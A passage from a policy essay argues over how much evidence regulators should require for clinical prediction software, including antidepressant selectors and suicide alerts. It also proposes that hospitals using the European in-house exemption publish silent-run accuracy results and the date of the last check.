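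These objections are much weaker for antidepressant selectors. Depression is common, patients stop or stay on a drug within weeks, and Cipriani and colleagues recruited 540 people in a little over two years. Requiring a randomised comparison before a company may claim that its software picks better drugs would delay a good product by a few years and keep out products that only predict who will recover. For a suicide alert that only prompts a conversation, it would be reasonable to require a silent run with enough events to catch large errors, results for each patient group, and a commitment to keep monitoring before market entry. If a service used the same score to refuse therapy or detain someone, there would again be a case for a trial, even if it were hard to run.

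Prediction tools that hospitals build for their own use need at least a public record. European hospitals that use the in-house exemption must already publish a declaration that identifies each device and states that it meets the safety requirements, but the declaration does not have to include the device's accuracy. Adding the results of the silent run and the date of the last check would take little work, and other hospitals could then see whether a similar model had failed before building their own.
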